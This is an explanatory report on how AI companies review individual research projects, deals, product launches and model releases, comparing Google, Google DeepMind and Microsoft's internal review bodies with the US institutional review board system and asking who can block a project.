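# Project-level review processes inside AI companies for research and launches

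## What is a project-level review, and what would make one strong?

In a project-level review, people inside a company examine one project, deal, feature or model before the company decides whether and how the work goes ahead. Google, Google DeepMind and Microsoft review their AI work this way, as do some banks and hospitals that use algorithms. The review body may be a standing committee, a specialist team or a single officer. It reviews the work of the project team, the people who want to do the research, sign the deal or launch the product.

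Such a review differs from a company's published principles, which apply to everyone and name no project, so somebody still has to work out what they mean for a particular product. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of governance practices, contrasts a code of ethics, which "relies on individuals to do the right thing with limited monitoring and enforcement", with an ethics committee, which approves and monitors particular projects. Many organisations have a code but no committee. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who work with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Thirteen reported a written policy on AI, but only eight reported a review board.

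Safety testing also differs from project-level review, because it produces the evidence that reviewers use to decide what to do. Suppose testers find that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in three conversations out of a thousand. Someone still has to decide whether the company should launch it, fix the fault first, or keep it away from patients. A company can do a lot of testing with very little review of this kind. Oversight by the board of directors is not a substitute either, since directors supervise the executives and the company's overall risks and seldom look at a single feature.

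### What comes under review, and what can come out

Companies review research, customer deals, product launches and frontier model releases. For research, reviewers ask whether an experiment should happen at all and, later, whether the company should publish the paper, code or data. In a customer deal, the technology may be unremarkable and the problem may lie entirely in how the buyer plans to use it. The same face-matching software can unlock a phone or pick protesters out of a crowd. (Microsoft calls the uses that need extra scrutiny "Sensitive Uses".) Reviews of product launches depend largely on details such as who sees the output and whether the feature is on by default. Frontier models, a company's most capable general-purpose systems, are harder to judge because nobody knows in advance what people will do with them. Reviewers therefore look at what the model can do, often under a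 frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what must be in place before release.

One review body may handle several of these. Google's undated one-page summary, *The AI Principles Review Process*, describes a single pipeline for research papers, product ideas and "other projects". A late review is riskier for some projects than for others, because a company can switch off a feature that turns out badly but cannot recall a paper, or a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded.

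Other than plain approval, a review can end in four ways. Advice is a recommendation that the project team may ignore. A condition is a change the team must make before going ahead. A hold pauses the project until something happens, such as a further test, and a block rejects it. Advice and conditions can look identical on paper, since both come as a list of suggested changes, and the difference becomes clear only when the team declines to make one of them.

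Some review bodies can make binding decisions, while others can only advise. Of the eight boards in the interviews by Hadley and colleagues, five could decide whether an algorithm went ahead and three could not. Both finance boards and three of the four health care boards had that power, but the only board at a technology company did not. One board is too few to judge the technology industry by, and the interviews date from 2023, but they show that a review body can meet and read documents without having the power to stop a project.

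### One feature, from intake to launch

A hypothetical example shows where each outcome can arise. A company sells software that transcribes office meetings. A project team wants to improve the transcripts' punctuation and give managers an "engagement score" for how attentive each employee seemed.

At intake, the project team fills in a form on what the feature does, whose data it uses and who will see the results. A reviewer sorts the requests by risk. The punctuation request gets plain approval the same afternoon, as most harmless work should. The scoring request goes to full review. Real review bodies sort requests similarly. An interviewee in finance told Hadley and colleagues that low-risk approvals could be almost instant, while complex ones took from two weeks to a month. An interviewee in health care described a process that took more than a year for tools that work inside electronic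 health records.

The reviewers first suggest showing the score to employees and not to their managers. The project team can decline this advice, and does, because managers pay for the software.

Two conditions come next: the score must be off by default, and the team must test it on speakers with a range of accents. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), an interview study of people who do AI ethics work in companies, describes demands being sorted in the same way. Product teams had to make essential changes before release, while fixes that would take longer got a lower priority. The risk is that once the product is out, a low-priority fix has to compete with every new feature the team wants to build.

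The accent test shows that the score wrongly marks one in twenty native speakers as inattentive, and one in five non-native speakers. The testers' work ends there, but the reviewers still have to decide what happens to the launch. They put it on hold until the team finds the cause. Two months later the team still hasn't found it, so the review body blocks the individual score and approves a reduced version that lists the topics a meeting covered without rating anyone.

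The head of product, who has already promised the score to customers at a conference, objects. The case now goes to a group of senior executives. Passing a hard or disputed case upwards like this is called escalation, and it shows how much power the reviewers have. If the executives can informally change the block to a condition, the reviewers were only giving advice.

Suppose the executives uphold the block and the cut-down feature ships. A retailer then asks to use the transcripts to choose which staff to lay off, which is a question about a customer's use. The company's scientists want to publish their failed method, which is a question about research. Releasing the language model underneath the software was a separate decision, perhaps made at another company. Four sets of reviewers may look at parts of this product, and quite possibly none of them will consider the layoffs.

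### The institutional review board as a yardstick

The obvious benchmark for the strength of a company's review is the institutional review board (IRB), the committee that must approve much research on human subjects in the United States. The IRB system grew out of the 1979 Belmont Report, a federal response to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, in which government researchers left poor Black men untreated to watch the disease progress. The rules are now in a federal regulation called the Common Rule (45 CFR part 46), which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and 15 other departments and agencies revised together in 2017 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

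HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires an IRB to have at least five members, including at least one scientist, at least one non-scientist, and at least one person who has no affiliation with the institution and no immediate family affiliated with it. A member with a conflicting interest in a project may answer the board's questions about it but may not otherwise take part in its review.

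The board can approve research, require changes or disapprove it. Approval at a full meeting takes a majority of the members present. The board can suspend or end its approval if researchers depart from its requirements or if subjects come to serious and unexpected harm. Under section 112, perhaps the most useful part of the regulation for this report, officials of the institution may reject research that the IRB has approved, but they "may not approve the research if it has not been approved by an IRB". The Food and Drug Administration's parallel regulation has the same rule, in eCFR's *Review by institution*.

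Refusing a study is still difficult. The chair, or an experienced member the chair picks, can approve a low-risk study alone, but only the full board can reject one. The board must then give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond.

Finally, the institution or its IRB must keep the proposals, the correspondence with researchers, and minutes that show who attended, how many members voted each way, why the board required changes or refused approval, and how it settled disputed points. They must keep these records for at least three years, and federal officials may inspect and copy them.

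The IRB rules are an imperfect standard. They require only one member from outside the institution, and a meeting can go ahead without that person because the quorum requires a non-scientist but not an unaffiliated member. Written rules also don't guarantee good judgement. The rules may also change. The same sections were still in the federal code in June 2026, but *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a newsletter piece hostile to the plan, reported that HHS was working on a proposal to lighten them. Still, the IRB is a worked example of a review with real powers, set out in public law, that thousands of researchers have had to go through.

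### Why most AI projects fall outside these rules

The engagement score would never have come before an IRB, for several separate reasons.

The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates under the policy, so it usually does not apply to a company that spends its own funds on its own software. The rule also counts only systematic work "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge" as research. A team building a feature to sell does not appear to meet that definition.

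Even at a university with federal grants, much AI research falls outside the Common Rule or is exempt from it. The rule defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information by interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, report that boards like the one at their university, Stanford, read "about" strictly, so a study of an algorithm rather than human behaviour has no human subjects. Some AI studies do have them, such as one described in *Human participants in AI research* (2023), in which people answered questionnaires before and after making music with generative systems. But the rule exempts many surveys, as well as the secondary use of identifiable information that is already public, which covers a fair amount of what developers collect from the web. *Resolving the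 Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (2022) points out that researchers at an institution bound by the rule cannot decide for themselves that their work is exempt, so someone else has to.

The deepest reason, separate from jurisdiction, is that under the regulation an IRB weighing risks "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". In a study of how well a chatbot can change voters' minds, the board would ask whether the volunteers consented and whether the experience might distress them, but it would not consider what the finished chatbot might do to an election. Yet effects of that sort are what people worry about with AI. Bernstein and colleagues distinguish between risks to human subjects and risks to human society.

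Nobody Hadley and colleagues interviewed thought an IRB was sufficient for overseeing AI. Several companies have ethics committees for their own studies of people, but those cover only a small part of what the companies build. The IRB's structure is worth borrowing, but its focus on studies of people is wrong for overseeing AI.

### Three questions to put to any review

Stripped of the medical setting, the Common Rule suggests three things to ask about a company's review body.

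**Who can block a project, and who can overrule them?** A formal power to block a project means little if the head of the product division can lift the block. It also means little if the reviewers never see the project, and one of the health-care boards in the interviews looked at algorithms only when developers asked it to. Reviewers without a veto can still have influence. Bernstein's group at Stanford ran a review in which researchers could not receive grants from a large AI programme until they had worked through the social risks of their proposals with a panel. The panel could only make recommendations, and the programme could have funded a project over its objection. In a survey afterwards, 58% of the researchers felt that the process had influenced the design of their project. Advice can evidently change a project when researchers have to discuss it before they get the money, but it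 cannot stop a team that wants to carry on.

**Who do the reviewers answer to?** The Common Rule requires a review board to include an outsider and excludes members with a stake in the project, but it doesn't specify who appoints or pays the members. That gap would matter more inside a company, because the reviewers are ordinarily employees and the same executive may set their budget and the launch date. Four of the people Hadley and colleagues interviewed described a single officer with the power to approve algorithms. Interviewees liked the speed and clear responsibility of that arrangement, but worried about conflicts of interest, narrow knowledge and what happens when the officer leaves. Committees avoid some of these problems, but five of the eight boards relied on volunteers, and one interviewee found it hard to get timely work from people whose main job was something else.

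**What does the company record, and what does it show?** Even the IRB is strong only on keeping records. Federal inspectors can read its minutes, but the Common Rule does not require anyone to publish them. A company outside the rule has no such inspector, and it may record very little or record everything and keep it private. In the 2023 interviews, companies' AI policies were generally available only to their own staff, and one person remarked that audit paperwork is of no use once lawyers have shielded it with legal privilege.

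## How do Google and Google DeepMind review projects?

Google built its review process after employees protested against a military contract. In 2017 the company had joined Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used machine learning to identify objects such as vehicles in drone footage. Several thousand employees signed a letter in 2018 asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and some resigned. In early June Google told its staff it would not renew the contract. A week later Pichai published the AI Principles, a short statement of what the company wanted from its AI and what it would refuse to build.

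Google's original AI Principles, which appear in its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022), list seven objectives and four areas that Google ruled out. The objectives include benefiting society, avoiding unfair bias and testing AI for safety. The excluded areas are technologies likely to cause overall harm; weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury; surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms; and anything whose purpose violates widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

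Somebody had to interpret even the list of bans project by project. Maven's software, for example, labelled objects in video, which left open whether injury was its principal purpose or whether that depended on what officers did with the labels. The ban on harmful technologies also had an exception for cases where Google believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

Google announced in a December 2018 blog post who would review its projects. A responsible innovation team would do the daily work and make the first assessments. Senior experts from across the company would provide specialist knowledge, and a council of senior executives would handle the hardest cases, including decisions that affected several products. Google said it had already carried out more than 100 reviews.

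### From intake to adjustment

In a one-page summary, Google divides its review procedure into intake, analysis, decision and adjustment, but warns that every review is different. *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, a 2022 Google blog post, adds some detail, though both documents are the company's own accounts.

A project reaches the reviewers in one of two ways. Any team can ask for advice, and the reviewers also look through a pipeline of new work. In the 2022 post, Google likewise writes that a team "can request" a review before launch. Google does not say in either document that a team must. If requests were the only route, a team that expected trouble could avoid review by not asking. The pipeline lets the reviewers find some of those projects anyway, but how many depends on how projects get into it, which Google doesn't explain. Once a project is under review, the reviewers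 identify the principles that apply to it.

In the analysis, reviewers estimate how large and how widespread the benefits and harms could be, and consult in-house specialists in privacy, security and fairness. They also give the project a risk rating, based on the effect on people and society "if solutions did not exist or were to fail". "Solutions" probably means safeguards, but it could also mean the product itself, in which case reviewers would be counting the harm of not building it.

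Next, the reviewers look at Google's past decisions. Google compares this to case law, in which courts follow earlier judgments in similar disputes, and gives facial recognition as an example. If a team wanted to sell a tool that names the people in a photograph of a crowd, its reviewers could start from Google's decisions about earlier face-recognition products rather than from the meaning of "socially beneficial". They would then ask whether the new tool differs in a way that matters, such as who can buy it. Their answer can become a precedent for the next team.

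Relying on precedent is a sensible way to apply vague principles. It saves time, and it makes it harder for a reviewer to approve a favoured team's project after refusing the same thing to someone else. But precedents can also loosen the rules, because later teams can cite every approval. Google keeps most of its decisions private, so outsiders can't check whether similar projects got similar treatment, whereas the losing side in a court can read earlier judgments and argue that they don't apply. Some of the case studies are fictional. Employees on a six-month ethics fellowship write scenarios about subjects such as deepfakes, and reviewers consult these along with the company's other case studies, according to Google's 2022 progress update.

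The reviewers then decide whether Google should pursue the application. In 2022 the possible results were approval, approval "with conditions or recommendations", and non-approval. The second category doesn't separate binding conditions from advice. The conditions Google mentions in its post are fairly mild. A common one was fairness testing with people from a range of backgrounds. Reviewers also often asked for a data card or model card, a document that explains how a team built and tested a dataset or model. The number of reviews that led to such a card rose by 68% in a year, though Google doesn't give the starting number.

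Some cases go up to senior executives. Under the 2018 announcement, these were the most difficult issues in general. By 2022 the group was called the Advanced Technology Review Council, and it made the final decision on new AI applications that might affect several product areas. Under that rule, a risky tool confined to one product might never reach the executives, because the rule doesn't consider risk. Google doesn't describe any appeal for a team that loses, or say how often the executives disagree with the reviewers.

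Adjustment comes last, although it includes technical tests, such as tests for unfair bias, that reviewers would surely want before deciding. The steps presumably overlap in practice. In this step, reviewers also suggest safeguards and, if necessary, consult outside advisers such as human rights experts. One case in the 2022 post concerned a dataset that tracks the world's land cover in near real time. The project team designed several safeguards with the reviewers, who also brought in the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, and BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights. The team then made the data and the model freely available.

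In another case, from the 2022 progress update, researchers asked for a review of a dataset for measuring gender errors in translation. The reviewers examined why the researchers had used Wikipedia biographies and how they had balanced men and women, and recommended a data card. Google picked both examples, and neither is a project that many people would have wanted to stop. (The update also covers a harder case, the image generator Imagen, which Google declined to release at the time.)

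Google had central reviewers, but its Cloud and Health divisions also had their own committees, and in 2022 the company added a process for consumer hardware. These committees could also deal with products already in use. For instance, the Health Ethics Committee worked on a policy for winding down Google's Covid-19 Community Mobility Reports if the quality of the data fell. The reports used location data to show how people's movements changed during the pandemic.

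### What the Responsible Innovation team did

The central reviewers belonged to the Responsible Innovation team, known inside Google as RESIN, which ran the AI Principles reviews. Its product-fairness group, ProFair, tested AI products for weaknesses and biases. In 2022, 423 volunteers in 98 offices, called "Principles Pioneers", helped by spending part of their working week advising on the Principles and stress-testing products.

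Google's RESIN team carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the Bard chatbot. OODA Loop's brief on the January 2024 news article *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, published under the same title, attributes the number to Google's annual report on its AI Principles work. Unnamed sources in the full article put the team at about 30 people. That is about ten reviews a week, or about 17 a year per person, on top of training and testing work, so most of the reviews were probably fairly light.

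It is hard to tell whether 500 is a lot. Google's 2022 post mentioned thousands of reviews since 2019, which implies at least 500 a year even before the rush to generative AI. If the two counts cover the same kind of review, RESIN's workload hardly grew in the year Google was hurrying to catch up with ChatGPT. But the earlier count could include reviews by other committees. A count of reviews also doesn't show how many projects RESIN refused.

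In January 2024 Jen Gennai, who had founded and led RESIN, left that role, and Google split the team, moving 90% of the staff to its trust and safety department. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) summarizes a process of "leadership reviews", in which executives with expertise in responsible AI weigh test results, safeguards and risks before deciding whether to launch. In the 2022 account, by contrast, specialist reviewers made the ordinary decisions and executives took the cases that cut across products.

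### DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council

DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had an internal review body called the Institutional Review Committee. Despite its name, it had none of the legal powers of an institutional review board. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, discussed the committee with the technology news site TNW in June 2023, two months after Google merged the laboratory with its Google Brain team to form Google DeepMind. *Inside Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety* (TNW, 2023) reports that the committee brought together machine learning researchers, ethicists, engineers and specialists in safety, security and policy. They met regularly to discuss ways to widen the technology's benefits, changes to research areas, and projects that needed more outside consultation. The article does not list refusing projects among these topics. DeepMind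 had also sought outside consultation before it released its protein-structure system, AlphaFold.

The Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) took over this role. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, a page on the company's website, listed Ibrahim and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility, as co-chairs in March 2026. The RSC "evaluates" DeepMind's research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles, "advising and partnering with research and product teams" on the highest-impact work.

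The page has no information on the council's other members, how it chooses its cases, or whether it can stop one. The verbs used to describe the council suggest that its role is advisory. *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI* (Belias, 2024), a slide presentation by DeepMind's head of product policy and partnerships, uses the same verbs, so the wording is not accidental.

The council may have a veto that the web page doesn't mention, since companies seldom publish their committees' powers. Even without one, a project team would be unwise to ignore advice from the chief operating officer. But that power would belong to her rather than the council, and it would end when she left.

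DeepMind also has an AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg. It works with the RSC on extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future systems about as capable as people across most mental tasks. DeepMind has not made public how the two councils would divide a case that concerned both.

### What the 2025 rewrite took away

RESIN and the RSC both judged projects against the AI Principles, so a change to the Principles affects reviews across the whole company. In February 2025 Google rewrote them and dropped the list of four areas it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance. The new version's three themes are bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. In its 2025 report, Google called it "core" to pursue AI where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Under the new version, human oversight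 should help projects respect international law and human rights, but these no longer rule out any area.

Under the old text, someone reviewing a contract similar to Maven, for software that helps an army choose targets, could argue that the software's principal purpose was to facilitate injury. The project team could dispute that description, but if the reviewer won the argument, the project was ruled out, however useful the software might be. Under the new text, the reviewer has to argue that the benefits don't substantially outweigh the risks. The team can reply that the software will shorten a war or spare civilians, and reviewers inside a technology company are badly placed to test such claims.

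Older precedents may also have lost force. If reviewers once rejected a surveillance tool because the Principles forbade it, they based that decision on a sentence Google has since deleted. People outside the company don't know whether reviewers still follow such decisions.

The change is easy to overstate, because the old ban on harmful technologies was already a balancing test and the weapons clause left plenty of room for argument. Reviewers can also cite other rules. An application that generates audio or video must include a way to trace the material's origin, such as Google's SynthID watermark, and one that is open to minors may need features for parental supervision. DeepMind had made separate pledges against lethal autonomous weapons, which Belias still listed in September 2024. Even so, the published rules now give a reviewer firmer grounds for delaying a video generator with no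 watermark than for refusing a targeting system.

### The Launch Review forum

Google's clearest description of a DeepMind review body's authority is in its *Progress Report* (2026), published in February. New models go to Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which "approves model releases" and can presumably refuse them. Google does not say who sits on the forum, who chairs it or how it reaches a decision.

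Products built on the models go through a different process, which includes what Google calls launch infrastructure and risk reviews by a central group of experts and several forums for particular applications. A new Gemini model and a Gmail feature that uses it would therefore go to different reviewers. That is reasonable, since hundreds of features may run on one model, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for a risk that appears only when the model and the feature are combined.

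The reviewers get some evidence from outside groups, which supply findings but have no vote. In a filing to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Google (2025) reported that independent groups design their own tests of its frontier models, and that the results go periodically to the internal team and to governance groups. Before launching Gemini 3, Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from evaluators such as Apollo Research.

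Google's report also introduces an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The council advises the board and management, which include its own members, on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI, so it does not review individual projects.

Google leaves the RSC out of this account of its forums, though the council apparently still existed. Its co-chair, Helen King, co-wrote the post that presented the report, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026), and the RSC was still on DeepMind's website a month later. Most likely, the RSC advised on research, projects and partnerships while the work was under way, and the Launch Review forum decided when a model could be released, but this is an inference from two short descriptions. Google appears never to have explained whether the RSC's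 advice reached the forum, or what would happen if the RSC found a model at odds with the AI Principles and the forum wanted to release it. Going by the published wording, the forum's decision would stand, because the forum approves launches and the RSC's role is advisory.

### Who accepts the risk under the Frontier Safety Framework?

For Google's most capable models, release also depends on its frontier safety framework. Google DeepMind lists four versions since May 2024. The latest, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), is version 3.1, from April. It centres on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. A model reaches one of these levels if it helps people with low to medium resources with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats enough to increase the severe harm Google would expect without it. Version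 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm.

Google normally tests a new frontier model before its first release outside the company. The tests include an alert threshold designed to be triggered before the model reaches a critical level. When it is triggered, staff analyse how close the model is to that level, with outside experts if needed, and plan a response, usually more safeguards. They then estimate the remaining risk for any model that has reached the alert threshold or a critical level. A model at a critical level also needs a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough to deploy. Google's written policy allows the release of such a model only after "the appropriate governance function" decides that the remaining risk is acceptable.

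The standard is looser than it sounds because reviewers may consider whether another company's model already has the same capability with weaker safeguards, in which case Google's release adds less risk. This has some logic, since withholding a model does little good if people can easily get an equally dangerous one elsewhere. But it also means that another company's careless release weakens the case for blocking a later one at Google. Google concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

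Google doesn't say who the governance function is. Version 2.0 of the framework, from February 2025, listed the AGI Safety Council, the RSC and a trust and safety compliance council among the bodies that might approve the response to an alert. The governance section of version 3.1 is a single paragraph about clearly defined responsibilities and "escalation procedures". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes much of the new version but objects that Google does not explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. That objection seems right. The Launch Review forum is the obvious candidate for the governance function, since it approves model releases, but nothing in the framework confirms this.

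The same unnamed governance function grants the main exception, which appears in a footnote. Google may skip the capability assessment for a low-risk external release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers. The governance function must first find that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached one of the thresholds. For a critical level, it also needs a safety case. In effect, reviewers rely on the small number of users to keep the risk acceptable.

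Google has not made public who decides on other departures from its rules, and writes only "we". A model can go ahead with less than the recommended security if "we otherwise assess" that its protection is adequate, perhaps because that protection matches what other companies apply to similar models, or if the benefits of openly releasing the model's weights outweigh the risks. A later version of a tested model needs a new assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the earlier reasoning. The rules are also lighter for use inside the company. If the danger is misuse, a model needs the governance function's approval only for external release. If the danger is that a model could speed up AI research or escape human control, high-risk uses inside Google need approval too.

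In a recent use of the framework, Google approved a model with a condition about who could have it. On 1 October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Google announced that it would keep its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being and release it only to vetted cybersecurity experts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes assessments against the critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, so the company seems not to have used the exception for small releases, though this looks like a case where it could have tried to.

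### After the reorganisation of 2026

By then Google had changed DeepMind's leadership. Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman, as Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported on 5 August. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, became the division's senior vice president, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026). A responsibility team of roughly 90 people was then due to move from DeepMind to Google's global affairs organisation in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

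It is unclear whether the RSC survived these changes, and Google appears to have made no public statement about it. King was DeepMind's vice-president for responsibility, so her staff were presumably among those who moved, and the council may now have a co-chair from outside the laboratory whose projects it reviews. It may equally have carried on as before, or stopped meeting. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* cites a Google statement, reported by the Wall Street Journal, that the move would strengthen the responsibility teams' "ability to inform safety for our models and products". That does not necessarily give the teams any power over the decisions they inform.

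The framework stayed the same. On 23 September, Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that version 3.1 was still the newest that Google DeepMind listed. The reorganisation did not require a revision because the framework names no review body, so Google can give the final decision on a Gemini release to a different committee without editing the document.

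## How does Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review work?

Microsoft has run its Sensitive Uses review since 2019. Employees have to report a planned use of AI to a central team if it could cause any of the harms on a list, whether or not anyone thinks the project breaks a rule. Google's reviewers instead start from a set of principles and ask whether a project fits them. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which develops the company's internal AI policies and advises teams on them, is in charge of the Sensitive Uses review.

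The review covers Microsoft's products and its deals with particular customers. Almost everything outsiders know about it comes from Microsoft, mainly from its yearly transparency reports and a training course.

### The three triggers

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) lists three criteria for Sensitive Uses review, and a system needs to meet only one. The first is a consequential impact on a person's legal status or life opportunities. Microsoft's example is a system that prioritises access to health care. The second is significant physical or psychological injury, which could happen if a factory's safety alert system failed to sound an alarm. The third is a risk to human rights, and Microsoft's example is computer vision in public spaces, which could restrict people's right to assemble.

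The criteria apply to foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so a team can't avoid review by saying its product is meant for something harmless. They have also become broader. The training course describes an earlier version, in which the first trigger was AI that might directly lead to the denial of a service such as a loan, housing or medical care. That wording might not have covered a system that only puts patients in order, without turning anyone away, but the current wording clearly does.

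Sensitive uses are different from restricted uses, which the Office of Responsible AI defines and updates. Microsoft explains in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed with the OECD, that restricted uses are subject to specific limits, typically on development or deployment, while a sensitive use requires notice to the Office and "additional governance steps". When the EU's AI Act banned practices such as social scoring, Microsoft created new restricted uses to match. Teams consult existing rules for restricted uses, but each sensitive use is judged individually.

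Microsoft gives some technologies extra attention as a class. It decided to analyse carefully every AI system that purports to infer people's emotional states, because scientists don't agree on what "emotions" are and such inferences may not hold across cultures (Microsoft, 2022). Sensitive Uses reviewers give guidance on the high-impact systems.

### Traffic stops and prisons

Microsoft's training module *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* gives the fullest account of a single case. A law enforcement agency asked Microsoft for a facial recognition system to check drivers' identities during traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and confirm prisoners' identities as they moved around inside.

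An employee submitted the three uses through a central intake tool. The tool sends each submission to a local Responsible AI Champ, an employee who explains the company's AI policies to colleagues in one part of the business. Microsoft trains its sellers and engineers to recognise the triggers. But reporting a deal may put the sale at risk, so sellers have a reason not to report it.

The Champ then gathered the facts with the Office of Responsible AI, the account teams and the customer, and followed a guided process to assess how the system would affect individuals and society. Champs also search past cases at this stage for guidance on similar scenarios, much as Google's reviewers do. If earlier guidance fits, the case apparently needs no further deliberation.

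The Champ took all three uses to the Sensitive Uses Working Group, part of an advisory committee on AI ethics called Aether. The group brought together experts from different fields to discuss the risks and recommend what to do about them. Harder cases could go to the full Aether Committee, which advised Microsoft's Senior Leadership Team. The leadership team decided "novel, high-impact cases". The module doesn't mention any of the three uses going beyond the working group.

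The working group decided on each use separately. It would not support facial recognition at traffic stops because it judged that neither the technology nor the "broader ecosystem" was mature enough to limit the harm from mistakes. According to the module, facial recognition is more likely to misidentify women and members of minorities, and a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest. Microsoft explained the problem to the agency, which dropped the idea.

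Microsoft approved the prison uses conditionally. It agreed to help build a proof of concept, provided that people kept appropriate control over the system, the agency trained its staff, and the agency and Microsoft could give each other feedback. The agency also had to come back to Microsoft before using the system for anything else. That last condition is a good one because a customer with a working tool will find new uses for it.

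Splitting the request was sensible because a prison has a known population and can control its cameras and lighting, whereas a patrol officer might point a camera at anyone. But the module doesn't cover whether prisoners could refuse to have their faces scanned, which seems an odd omission when human rights concerns are one of the triggers for review.

Microsoft has also described refusing a local police department in California that wanted to use real-time facial recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras during patrols. The company called this use "premature" too, according to *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*, a May 2023 Biometric Update article about a Microsoft report on governing AI. The wording and setting are so close to the training case that the two may well be the same request, in which case Microsoft's two best-described refusals are one.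 Microsoft said it had also declined to build or deploy other applications after concluding they did not fit its principles and internal rules.

### From Aether to the Office of Responsible AI

The working group belongs to an older arrangement. In Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies team does the reviewing, as part of a program that the Office of Responsible AI leads. Its members have backgrounds in fields such as engineering, cybersecurity, law and the social sciences. For complex questions they can call on a Sensitive Uses Panel of colleagues from research, policy and engineering who know about human rights, privacy or security. The panel seems to do much of what the Aether working group did. Aether itself still appears in the 2025 report, among the groups that help to identify and manage risks, but no longer as a step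 in the procedure. (The Ethics and Society team, which Microsoft laid off in 2023, was a separate group.)

It is less clear what replaced the highest level of review. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the company's Responsible AI Council. The other members are corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and the rest of the business, each accountable for how their own group follows the AI rules. Below them, division leads and Champs do the daily work. The Council meets quarterly to oversee the company's progress, and Microsoft's responsible AI leaders also report regularly to a board committee.

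This description doesn't give the Council a role in individual cases. The Council could hear a few very difficult ones, but it meets only four times a year, so it is poorly suited to settling a dispute about a product launching next month. The Senior Leadership Team may still make those decisions, as the training module describes. Microsoft has not explained in either of its last two transparency reports who now handles disputed cases.

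### The larger stream of generative AI releases

Most of Microsoft's AI products never go through Sensitive Uses review. Those that use generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code, go through a separate release review. Before release, the team goes over its plans for managing the risks with experts from across the company's responsible AI staff, who add recommendations and requirements.

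Many of these cases are changes to existing products. In 2024, Microsoft saw more teams replace an application's underlying model, add images or audio, or support new languages. Reviewing these changes makes sense because a new model can behave quite differently behind the same interface, but it also means the number of cases rises whenever models improve.

Microsoft has automated the sorting to cope with the volume. An employee answers a few factual questions about the product, and the system assigns it a risk level and a matching set of requirements. Microsoft doesn't list the questions in its 2026 report, but they might include whether a product can send messages by itself or whether children can use it. Such questions are easier for a non-expert to answer than "Is this high-risk?", and they leave an optimistic team less room to understate its product's risks. However, the system can sort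 products only by the risks its questions cover. Microsoft also added quality controls to check that the assessments suit the products, though it doesn't explain how these work.

A product's risk level also affects who tests it. Microsoft said in its OECD filing that product teams generally do their own manual red teaming, or adversarial testing, unless a product is designated high-risk, in which case the independent AI Red Team does it. The Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, while teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases in the year to June 2026. The periods differ and one operation may cover several products, but most releases presumably rely on testing by the people who built them.

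### Who can withhold approval?

Microsoft has described the result of a Sensitive Uses review in several ways. In the training module, teams receive "advice", including advice not to go ahead with certain projects. In the 2025 report, a review ends in requirements that often go beyond the company's general rules. In the 2026 report, the Office of Responsible AI works with teams "to provide guidance". The wording matters because teams must meet a requirement, whereas guidance sounds like advice, but Microsoft does not appear to have announced any change in the reviewers' powers.

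Microsoft can refuse a project, as it did in the traffic-stop case. It hasn't made public whether the authority to refuse one today lies with the review team, the head of the Office of Responsible AI, or an executive above both. It also doesn't describe how a project team could appeal.

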